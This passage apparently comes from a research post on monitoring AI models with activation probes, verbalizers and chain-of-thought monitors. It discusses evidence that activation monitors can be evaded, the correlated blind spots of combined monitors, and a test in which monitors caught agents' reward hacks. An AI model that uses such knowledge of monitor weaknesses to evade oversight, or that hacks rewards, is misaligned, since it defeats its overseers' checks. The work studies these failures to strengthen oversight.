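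The evidence so far comes mainly from probes. Ferreira and colleagues cite experiments by Gupta and Jenner and by Bailey and colleagues in which monitors that read activations could be evaded. Some designs were less vulnerable than others, which is partly why Ferreira and colleagues chose their own probe. A probe is much simpler than a verbalizer, so these results don't show how quickly a verbalizer would fail. But they do show that reading activations doesn't by itself protect a monitor from evasion, and a developer who wants to rely on a verbalizer would be wise to keep it out of training.

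### Using several monitors together

Since every monitor misses something, a developer could combine a chain-of-thought monitor with probes for known problems and a verbalizer for unexpected ones. How much the combination helps depends on whether the monitors miss the same cases. If two monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the bad cases, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose the chain-of-thought monitor misses 30% and the verbalizer 50%. If their misses are unrelated, both miss only 15%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss about 26%, so the verbalizer adds little. False alarms add up as well. Two monitors that each flag 5% of innocent cases could together flag up to 10%.

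There are good reasons to expect the failures of verbalization and chain-of-thought monitoring to be somewhat correlated. A verbalizer may share the blind spots of the model it was copied from. The same language model may read both the chain of thought and the verbalizer's explanations, and make the same mistake with each. If a habit is so well practised that a model doesn't write about it, the model's activations may not represent it in words either.

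The experiment on monitors is the most direct evidence that the two monitors make different errors, since the NLA caught some hacks that the chain-of-thought monitor missed. But different errors aren't always useful, because an alarm that went off at random in 20% of cases would also catch about 20% of what the other monitor missed. A better comparison would fix the number of false alarms and count how many more bad cases the two monitors catch together than the chain-of-thought monitor catches alone. It would also have to use explanations of the agent's own activations, which is one of the experiments that team would like to see next.
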